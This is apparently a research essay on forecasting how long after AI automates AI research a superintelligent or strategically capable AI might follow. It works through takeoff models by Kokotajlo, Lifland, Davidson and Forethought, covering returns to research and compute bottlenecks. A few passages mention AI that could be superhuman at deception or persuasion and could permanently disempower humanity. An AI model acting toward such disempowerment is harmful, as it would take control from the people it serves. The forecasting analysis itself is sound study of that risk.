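However, companies with a lot of compute can't necessarily get more quickly. Davidson notes that much recent progress came from using a growing share of the world's chips to train AI, which can't continue forever, and that chips may become harder to improve as they approach physical limits. Both problems are more likely if human-level AI arrives late. Companies in 2045 might have far more chips than companies in 2028 but be much less able to increase their training compute rapidly during takeoff. Kokotajlo's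 argument is strongest if better software can produce most of the progress on existing chips, while Davidson's is stronger if takeoff needs much more compute than companies have when it starts.

The two arguments also assume different reasons for the delay. If automated research comes late because AI is hard to improve, the remaining progress will probably be slow as well. But takeoff could be very fast if the cause was a ban on large training runs, or a single missing idea that delayed it while data centres kept growing. The correlation between A and L is therefore an average over different kinds of delay. It is probably positive, since difficulty seems the most likely reason for a delay of decades, but anyone who learned the actual reason should use that instead of the average.

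### Means, and milestones that may never arrive

Unlike medians, means can be subtracted reliably, because the mean of B always equals the mean of A plus the mean of L, whether or not the waits are skewed and however they depend on each other. In the worked example, the mean of A is 5 years and the mean of B is 7.5 years under all three relationships, so the mean lag is 2.5 years.

But 2.5 years is a poor guide to what will probably happen, because two of the three possible lags are a year or less. A mean also exists only if both milestones are certain to arrive eventually. Davidson's framework allows some probability that no amount of compute would be enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. If there is even a 1% chance that a milestone never arrives, its mean date is infinite. If both mean dates are infinite, the mean lag is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

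Even when every milestone arrives, a small chance of a very late arrival can change the mean date a lot. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. If AGI arrived around 2500 on average in those futures, rather than around 2100, his mean date would be 24 years later, but his median would be the same. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion on which of those dates is more likely.

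Quantiles can describe a lag even if the second milestone may never arrive. Suppose that after research parity there is a 40% chance of strategically capable AI within a year, 65% within three years, and 80% within ten years, with a 20% chance that it never comes. The median lag is then between one and three years, and the 90th percentile is "never". Any forecast of a lag has to be conditional on the first milestone arriving, because otherwise there is no lag to measure.

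Making the forecast conditional on B as well can distort it. Davidson's takeoff probabilities assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100, so a takeoff that began in 2095 could last no more than five years. Late starts would seem to produce short lags, whatever effect compute actually has. This may not matter much with a deadline as distant as 2100, but considering only futures in which both milestones arrive by 2035 could make the lag look much shorter than it is.

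### How to ask for a lag

The best way to learn what lag forecasters expect is to ask them directly, assuming the first milestone arrives on a particular date. Cotra does this in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She compares fast and slow views of takeoff by supposing that AI automates all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028, then asking how many years of progress in physical technology would follow in each calendar year. She notes that people who expect a slow takeoff would probably also expect this automation to come later. Fixing the date keeps that disagreement separate from the one about speed.

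A question about strategically capable AI might read: "Suppose an AI company reaches research parity in January 2029, its compute is still growing at today's rate, and no government has forced a slowdown. What is the chance that AI is strategically capable within three months, one year, three years and ten years, and what is the chance that it never is?" Forecasters should also be able to answer that AI was strategically capable before parity, since the lag can be negative. They can answer the same question for parity in 2033 and 2040, and for a world in which a ban delayed parity while chips piled up. If a forecaster's answers barely change, they think the lag is nearly independent of the date of parity.

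The question has to mention slowdowns because forecasters treat them differently. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulatory obstacles but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, and he says this may be a mistake. A forecaster who included such action could estimate a longer lag than his while agreeing with him about the technology.

The wording of the question also affects the dates. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics whose answers changed greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability, so it is worth asking both ways and having the forecaster reconcile the answers. The same survey shows that subtracting one date from another can be very misleading. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but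 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Subtracting gives a lag of 69 years, although machines better than people at every task could presumably do every job already.

Once a forecaster has given conditional answers, they can be combined into an overall lag by weighting each by the probability of its starting date. Here is an invented forecast, which assumes that research parity arrives eventually:

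| Research parity arrives in | Probability | Chance that the lag is under a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2027–2029 | 50% | 60% |
| 2030–2034 | 30% | 40% |
| 2035 or later | 20% | 20% |

The overall chance of a lag under a year is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 46%, so the median lag is more than a year. If parity arrives before 2035, the chance rises to 42/80, or 52.5%, and the median lag is less than a year. The forecaster could truthfully report either median, so a published lag should always include the conditions under which it was calculated.

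The forecast should also give several quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, or the chance that the lag is shorter than each of several lengths. A median alone doesn't show how likely a short lag is. Lifland gave a 30% chance that the lag from an Automated Coder to superintelligence would be less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would be less than three. Once research parity arrives, the forecaster can drop the rows for other dates and keep the one for the date it happened.

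## How do models turn faster research into calendar time?

Lifland's percentages come partly from a numerical model of AI research. Models of this kind estimate how much research separates two milestones and how fast a company would get through it. Better AI does better research, so the speed keeps changing. A step that would take human researchers six years might take a company with good AI eight months.

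### Human-only time and the speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a simple version of this method in the takeoff forecast they published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. For each pair of milestones, they estimated the human-only time, the time the company's human researchers would need to get from one to the other without help from AI. For this estimate, they assumed that the company couldn't hire more people, buy more chips, or train a model with more compute than it used to reach the earlier milestone.

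They also estimated a speedup for each milestone, meaning how many times faster AI software would improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. If a step would take human researchers four years on their own and the speedup stays at 5, it takes four fifths of a year. But AI gets better during the step, so they ran a simulation in which the speedup rose gradually from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

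A short formula gives nearly the same results. Let H be the human-only time in years, m₀ the speedup at the start and m₁ the speedup at the end. Suppose the speedup rises geometrically, so that each further 1% of the work multiplies it by the same factor. When the company has done a fraction x of the work, the speedup is

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

A small part of the work, dx, would take people H dx years, so it takes the company H dx / m(x) years. Integrating from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the total time:

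T = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With H = 6, m₀ = 4 and m₁ = 25, the time is 6 × 0.21 / 1.83, or about 0.69 years. The company spends almost six months on the first half of the work and less than two and a half on the second half.

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so it is worth seeing what happens when one of them is wrong by a factor of three:

| What changes | H | m₀ | m₁ | Lag in years |
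|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Human-only time is three times as long | 18 | 4 | 25 | 2.06 |
| Human-only time is a third as long | 2 | 4 | 25 | 0.23 |
| Starting speedup is a third as large | 6 | 1.33 | 25 | 1.45 |
| Starting speedup is three times as large | 6 | 12 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Final speedup is a third as large | 6 | 4 | 8.33 | 1.06 |
| Final speedup is three times as large | 6 | 4 | 75 | 0.48 |

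An error in the human-only time changes the lag by the same factor. An error in the starting speedup matters somewhat less, because the company still reaches a speedup of 25 by the end. If the human-only time is three times as long as expected and the starting speedup is a third as large, the lag is 4.4 years. If both are wrong by the same factors in the opposite direction, the lag is about six weeks.

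The lag also depends on how the speedup rises. If the speedup rose from 4 to 25 by equal amounts rather than equal ratios, the lag would be 0.52 years. If it stayed at 4 until the company finished the work, the lag would be 1.5 years.

This speedup compares researchers who have AI with people who face the same problems without it, whereas progress acceleration compares progress now with progress in the past, when the problems may have been easier. If the problems have become twice as hard, a speedup of 4 makes progress only twice as fast as it used to be.

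Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the AI Futures Project's original model of when AI would automate coding mistakenly treated a doubling of research productivity as a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. As a result, the model predicted coding automation too early. The takeoff forecast didn't have this problem, because an estimate of how long humans alone would take can already allow for the work getting harder.

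### The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast

The forecast started from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario. It then went through a Superhuman AI Researcher (under the older definition, which required great speed and many copies) and a superintelligent AI researcher before reaching superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these medians:

| Step | Human-only years | Speedup at start | Speedup at end | Simulated lag in years |
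|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 | 5 | 25 | 0.3 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.16 |

The formula gives 0.30 years for the middle step and 0.16 for the last, the same as the simulation. It gives 0.4 years for the step from superhuman coder to SAR, which is a little too long because the four years apply only if the superhuman coder isn't already a SAR, and the simulation included a 15% chance that it is.

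The three median lags add up to about nine months, but, again because of skew, the median for the whole interval was about a year, with superintelligence in April 2028. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

This forecast is short mainly because research speeds up so much near the end. The last step would take humans alone longer than the other two combined, yet it takes the least time in the forecast. It is also the step Kokotajlo and Lifland knew least about. Their 80% interval for how long it would take humans alone ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and they thought the upper end was probably too high.

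They estimated the four years from superhuman coder to SAR by imagining what the coder might still lack. It might only need new training environments that taught research skills, which they thought human engineers could build in about two years. If training in those environments took much more compute, people would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, and the step would take about five years. They also guessed five years if the obstacle was scientific, such as an AI needing too much data to learn to judge research, based on how quickly researchers had overcome similar obstacles in the past decade.

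For the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher, they assumed that every doubling of total research effort improves AI researchers by the same factor. They supposed that the field would have put in about ten years of effort, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. If reaching SAR took five more years of human work, total effort would have grown from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. They defined the next step as twice as large, so effort would have to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 to about 34, which accounts for the 19 years.

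The result depends heavily on the five-year guess. If getting from the median researcher to a SAR took ten years, effort would double from 10 to 20, and would then have to quadruple to 80. The next step would take 60 human-only years, about three times the 19 that Kokotajlo and Lifland derived from their guess.

Estimating the speedups took as much judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Much of the benefit would come from using chips better. A team could use all of the company's chips for a while without leaving them idle while it wrote code. It could also test ideas in smaller experiments, catch bugs before a run began, and stop failed runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for these gains, with a deduction because copies of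 one AI share blind spots, and got a speedup of 5.8, but settled on 5.

For a SAR, they began with a company whose researchers all worked 30 times as fast. Each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thought, which they guessed would cut the speedup from 30 to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple the speedup, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. After an allowance for shared blind spots, the estimated speedup was 26. They also got an estimate of 24 by adjusting the answers that five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave to a similar question. But when they listed every benefit of a SAR separately and multiplied their guesses, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

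Kokotajlo and Lifland based the factor of 2.5 on a survey of eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also used the survey to estimate the later speedups. The median answer was that research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above a SAR, so they multiplied 25 by 3.25², or about 10, to get 250. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research at the same rate far beyond human ability.

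Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered the same questions and expected slower progress. Their combined median was 0.55 years from superhuman coder to SAR, and one year from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher. Only four of them answered the first question and three the second, but their answers show how much the result can change when other people choose the inputs.

The simulation also used a single value for each speedup and left out growth in compute. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was probably the human-only times, because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. A researcher can say how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow a current project, but hardly anyone has a basis for saying how long people would need to build a superintelligence without AI.

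### Davidson's compute-centric model

An older approach avoids the question by measuring the remaining work in effective compute. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

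A company can cross this gap by improving its algorithms, getting more computation per dollar, or spending more on training. Davidson first calculated how long this would take if people used the new AI only for demonstrations. Effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

He then simulated the process in more detail. Adding bottlenecks in human research and investment lengthened the interval to about 12 years. Letting AI take over part of the work on software, hardware and the wider economy shortened it to about five, because AI then helped to improve itself and raise money for its own development.

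Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs reduced the median further, to 2.9 years. One reason was that human-level AI might be fairly easy to build, in which case the gap can't be very large. Another was that AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would already be doing much of it when the interval began. The 10th percentile was 0.8 years and the 90th was 12.5.

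These results are an imperfect guide to the lag after research parity. Davidson's interval starts when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work, and companies may reach parity well after that. His median was 4.3 years when he counted only tasks in software and hardware research, from 20% to 100%, but much of that interval would still come before parity.

Davidson spent less effort on what happens after human-level AI. He expected superintelligence within another year because human-level AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort produced ten times the progress, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since researchers duplicate each other's work and good ideas run out.

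According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicted human-level AI in about 2040 with Davidson's original inputs. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model by Epoch AI that uses much of the same framework, puts human-level AI in 2034.

Faster growth should make the interval both earlier and shorter. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, Davidson's first calculation would give four years instead of eight. But new data on growth are little help in judging whether the gap is four orders of magnitude. Davidson based that figure on weak evidence from biology and machine learning, and an error of two orders of magnitude would change the answer by half.

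### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 simulates the research process itself, so it doesn't need estimates of human-only time. In the simulation, people and AI do a company's coding. Their labour and the company's compute determine how many experiments it can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The company's software becomes more efficient as it learns. More efficient software and more training compute produce AI with better coding ability and research taste, and the cycle repeats with the improved AI.

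The first stage of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a coding staff. The group estimated the effective compute needed for this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons to that point. It allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the one before.

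METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the single parameter for that last allowance could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model relies on more direct measures of how much AI helps researchers, but it treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it isn't meant to predict takeoff.

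The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste because they have different limits. Faster coding is soon held back by the shortage of chips for experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. Better taste isn't limited in the same way, because an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same compute, although taste must also have some limit.

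The second stage runs from an Automated Coder to a SAR. It is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows. An Automated Coder with the taste of a company's median researcher would have much less to learn than one with the taste of a beginner. Almost nobody had measured how fast AI's taste improves, so the AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to top human performance at other tasks.

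In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the simulation runs until AI reaches superintelligence. Progress can keep accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it slows down, and the company may need much more compute to get there.

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave these chances for the lag from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, which he then adjusted:

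| | Under one year | Under three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model with Lifland's inputs | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own forecast | 30% | 60% |

Lifland made a much larger change to the three-year figure because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software does, though he thought a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. He expected them to change the slower takeoffs most, because they could still bring superintelligence within three years when better research taste alone couldn't keep progress accelerating. He also thought a company with a huge supply of AI labour would choose research that needed less compute, which the model doesn't account for either.

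He also expected any undiscovered mistakes to make takeoff slower on average, as with his date for the Automated Coder, but he thought the reasons for a faster takeoff were stronger. On AXRP he gave a median of two years from an Automated Coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years, or perhaps a bit more.

The new model generally predicts a slower takeoff than the April 2025 forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives a 38% chance that takeoff, measured from the arrival of a superhuman coder, will be at least as fast as the earlier forecast's median. But it also gives less weight to extremely slow takeoffs, because it lets compute grow as companies keep buying chips. The earlier forecast held compute fixed, so progress could stall for decades if better software wasn't enough to sustain it.

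### The August 2026 version

Before August 2026, a better algorithm in the AI Futures Project's model improved the simulated company's AI as soon as researchers discovered it. In reality, a company has to train a new AI with the algorithm before its AI gets better at research, so the project began to simulate training runs. This made takeoff in the model somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

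Training time matters most when research is fastest. Suppose getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence takes four generations of AI, and each one takes six weeks to train. Training alone would take 24 weeks, even if each generation designed the next in an afternoon. Those 24 weeks would make little difference if the same takeoff needed five years of research. A company could use shorter training runs, but they would usually produce weaker models.

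Lifland also changed two of his inputs in the opposite direction. After seeing results from a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, he concluded that AI's taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of top researchers' advantage over median ones from 3.7 times to 4 times. Kokotajlo already used 3 for the rate of improvement and left it there. The two forecasters therefore used the same equations but had quite different views of research taste, the skill that matters most for a fast takeoff.

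The August version also has new ways to predict when the lag begins. The one the AI Futures Project prefers uses coding uplift, the labour uplift of a company's programmers. The group subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that AI that doesn't help at all scores zero, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift is 2 now, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

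5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. If an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 32 instead, as in the full model's median case, it would arrive less than four months later, so the definition of the milestone matters much less here than it does with time horizons. The doubling time matters more, since a doubling every ten months would move the date to early 2030.

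A more basic objection, from a reader of the update, is that a large uplift in programmers' productivity doesn't prove that a company could do without them, because AI might produce nothing on its own. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If a few tasks turned out to be unusually hard to automate, uplift could keep rising for some time without producing an Automated Coder.

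The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and kept the time-horizon method as a third option. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. These dates also mark only the start of the lag, so their agreement is not evidence about how long it will last.

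The model still did not include AI's effect on the supply of chips. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, corrected for this by hand. For each simulation, he drew a maximum length for the lag from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. A simulated lag of 20 years would therefore have a 75% chance of being cut to ten years or less.

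Halstead also worried about delays that nobody had thought to include, as training time had been until recently. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum lag of six months, so a simulated lag of two months would become six. These limits are plausible guesses, but they show that the model's equations alone don't determine the chances of a very short or very long lag.

The forecasters also agreed to assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had already been doing this, although the published documentation implied that they were allowing for government intervention and other slowdowns. A lag from the August forecasts therefore doesn't include any delay that would result if governments or companies deliberately slowed down.

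### From research ability to strategic ability

The biggest weakness of these models for estimating the lag to strategically capable AI is that they represent AI research ability in detail but other abilities only roughly. In the April 2025 forecast, the final step goes from an AI vastly better than people at AI research to one vastly better at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that learning the other skills would be about half as hard as getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one, because they expected much of the AI's skill to carry over. At a speedup of 250 or more, the whole final step takes about two months, and part of that goes to further improvement in research, which leaves very little time for the other skills.

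To predict when TED-AI and superintelligence will arrive, the AI Futures Model also converts research ability into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project calls very rough. The simulation tracks coding and research taste, but not persuasion, negotiation or the ability to hold a coalition together. If researchers found that AI was improving at AI research but not at negotiation, the only input they could change would be the conversion.

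Davidson said his framework could predict when AI might automate 30% of research and development, or add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but not when AI would be superhuman at persuasion or deception. He thought the two kinds of milestone were plausibly correlated. He also believed that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently, but this was his judgement, not a result of the simulation.

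The models' lag will be too long if AI becomes strategically capable before it qualifies as TED-AI, and too short if AI also needs experience that faster software research can't provide. Suppose a model gives eight months from research parity to TED-AI, but learning to run large organisations also takes a year of practice in real ones. Strategically capable AI then arrives 12 months after parity if the practice starts at parity, or 20 months after if only a TED-AI is good enough to begin.

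## What decides whether the speedup grows or fades?

Once AI does all of a company's research, each improvement in the AI software lets the company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. It also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next will take more work. Research keeps getting faster if the supply of research labour grows faster than the work needed for each improvement, and slows down if the work grows faster.

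Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The pace stays the same if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling.

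### From r to b

The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input is all the research anyone has ever done on the software. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

A single doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). If the total starts at X, the company has to do X × (2^(1/r) − 1) of new research. The following doubling starts from a total 2^(1/r) times as large, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But if AI does all the research and the company's compute is fixed, the company now has twice as much labour. The new doubling therefore takes b times as long as the one before, where

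b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. Here are the lengths of five successive doublings, in months, if the first takes six months:

| Doubling | b = 0.7 (r ≈ 2.1) | b = 1 (r = 1) | b = 1.2 (r ≈ 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
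| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 1.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 45 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. Another five would take less than three months at b = 0.7, but more than nine years at b = 1.2. At b = 0.7, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first 20 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as b, because every other entry in the table scales with it. A short lag doesn't require r to be above 1. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, progress would slow from the start, but the software would still become about 30 times as efficient within a year.

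The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in a month. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They add a parameter, p, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubles:

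b = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Their best guess for p is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress only 23% faster. With that value, the 17 months in the table become about 24.5, and the 45 become about 34. Whether r is above or below 1 still determines whether progress accelerates, but it makes much less difference over the first few doublings.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before AI research is automated by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast the number of human researchers improving it has grown.

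Epoch AI estimated r for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 and got a median of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Daniel Eth and Davidson, who collected these figures for Forethought, gave most weight to image recognition because it is the closest to today's AI. They also made a crude estimate of 4 for algorithms of all kinds, based on efficiency in the median class of algorithms growing by 28% a year while the supply of programmers grew by about 7%.

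These data have serious weaknesses. Epoch AI counted researchers by counting authors of relevant papers, which ignores changes in their skill. It measured the compute needed to train image-recognition systems, but the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Available compute was also growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

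Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for these problems one at a time:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---:|
| None (image-recognition data) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
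| Returns get worse before AI automates research | 1.2 |

They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. But the final median depends on a series of rough judgements. To adjust from 1.4 to 2.8, they assumed that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments had suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity had suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the median r would have been almost exactly 1.

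Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises another problem with the historical data. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software has improved, and correcting them raises r. But much of the measured improvement may come from a few innovations that work better at larger training scales. A company that couldn't increase its compute would gain less from them, so r might be lower than the historical estimate once compute was fixed.

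### How far could acceleration go?

Software can't improve forever on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden guess how much room is left by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in learning to be an adult expert. If training the first AI to automate research takes 10^28, matching the brain's efficiency would allow a 10,000-fold improvement. They think AI could go well beyond the brain's efficiency, because a brain can't directly share what it learns with other brains and takes in only a little data in a lifetime. They put the total room for improvement at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, and call the uncertainty massive.

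In their simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. At the median, progress accelerates for the first few orders of magnitude and then slows. They also assume that automation at first makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Forethought gives these results for a company whose compute never grows:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
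|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

If strategically capable AI is about three years of progress beyond automated research, the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, these results make a lag of under a year more likely than not. If it is ten years of progress beyond, they make a lag that short unlikely without more compute.

The simulations assume that full automation arrives all at once. In reality, weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for its successors. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual transition, which started earlier and with more room for improvement. The chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%.

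### Feedback through research taste

The AI Futures Project's forecasters use their model to look for a similar feedback loop in research taste. Suppose AI has fully automated research, and the company's compute and coding ability have stopped improving. Better taste still gets more out of each experiment, and the company can use the results to train AI with better taste. If each doubling of research uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software research) then takes less time than the one before, the forecasters call it a taste-only singularity.

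The result depends on two rates. Let β measure how much harder improvements become to find, so that each doubling of software efficiency means the next one needs 2^β times as much research effort. Let m be the number of times the value of AI's taste doubles with each doubling of efficiency. The ratio between successive doublings of uplift is then

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median case of AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next about 24% harder but makes AI's taste only about 19% more valuable, so progress slows and b is 1.2. The uncertainty is large, with b below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7, roughly the value in the earlier model for *AI 2027*, in 17%.

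This b isn't directly comparable with Forethought's, because one doubling of uplift takes about four doublings of software efficiency. With each doubling of efficiency, progress gets about 5% slower under the AI Futures Project's median inputs and about 3% faster under Forethought's. The two groups measure software somewhat differently, but both central estimates are close to the line between slowing down and speeding up, and neither group is sure which will happen.

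The December distribution also leaves out growth in compute and further gains from coding, both of which speed up takeoff in the full model. It predates the changes in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's higher inputs for research taste would lower b, while simulating training runs slows takeoff.

### Can labour replace chips?

Sceptics of a software explosion think a shortage of chips for experiments will stop it. They argue that once automated researchers are using a company's chips as well as possible, extra labour adds nothing. Progress then slows because each new improvement takes more experiments than the last.

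How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the speed of research no matter how much labour the company has. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates the limit for a case where labour and compute start out equally important. It comes to 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the original speed:

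| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that, at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved even tenfold. Other estimates by economists imply maximum speedups of about 2 to 100 times.

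Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. He believes σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of compute might not matter much until late in an explosion.

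But that range still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the lag. Under Davidson's formula, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast if σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ = 1. A million times as much labour makes it about 24 times as fast if σ = 0.83 and 1,000 times as fast if σ = 1.

Automated researchers could also need less compute. They could choose and check experiments more carefully, and they could extrapolate from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also work on prompting, fine-tuning and the software tools around a model, which takes less compute than training a new one. When algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given kind.

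The sceptics' best answer is that small experiments may not be informative enough. If an idea has to be tested on something close to the largest current models, better algorithms don't help, because companies use the gains to make their largest models more capable. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it hasn't.

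Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute substitute easily for each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute.

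The companies did shift heavily, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, high enough that compute would not limit speed. But Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Under this assumption, companies were buying more compute largely because each experiment had become bigger. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

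The data can't show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes, in effect, that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes the lower estimate especially unreliable.

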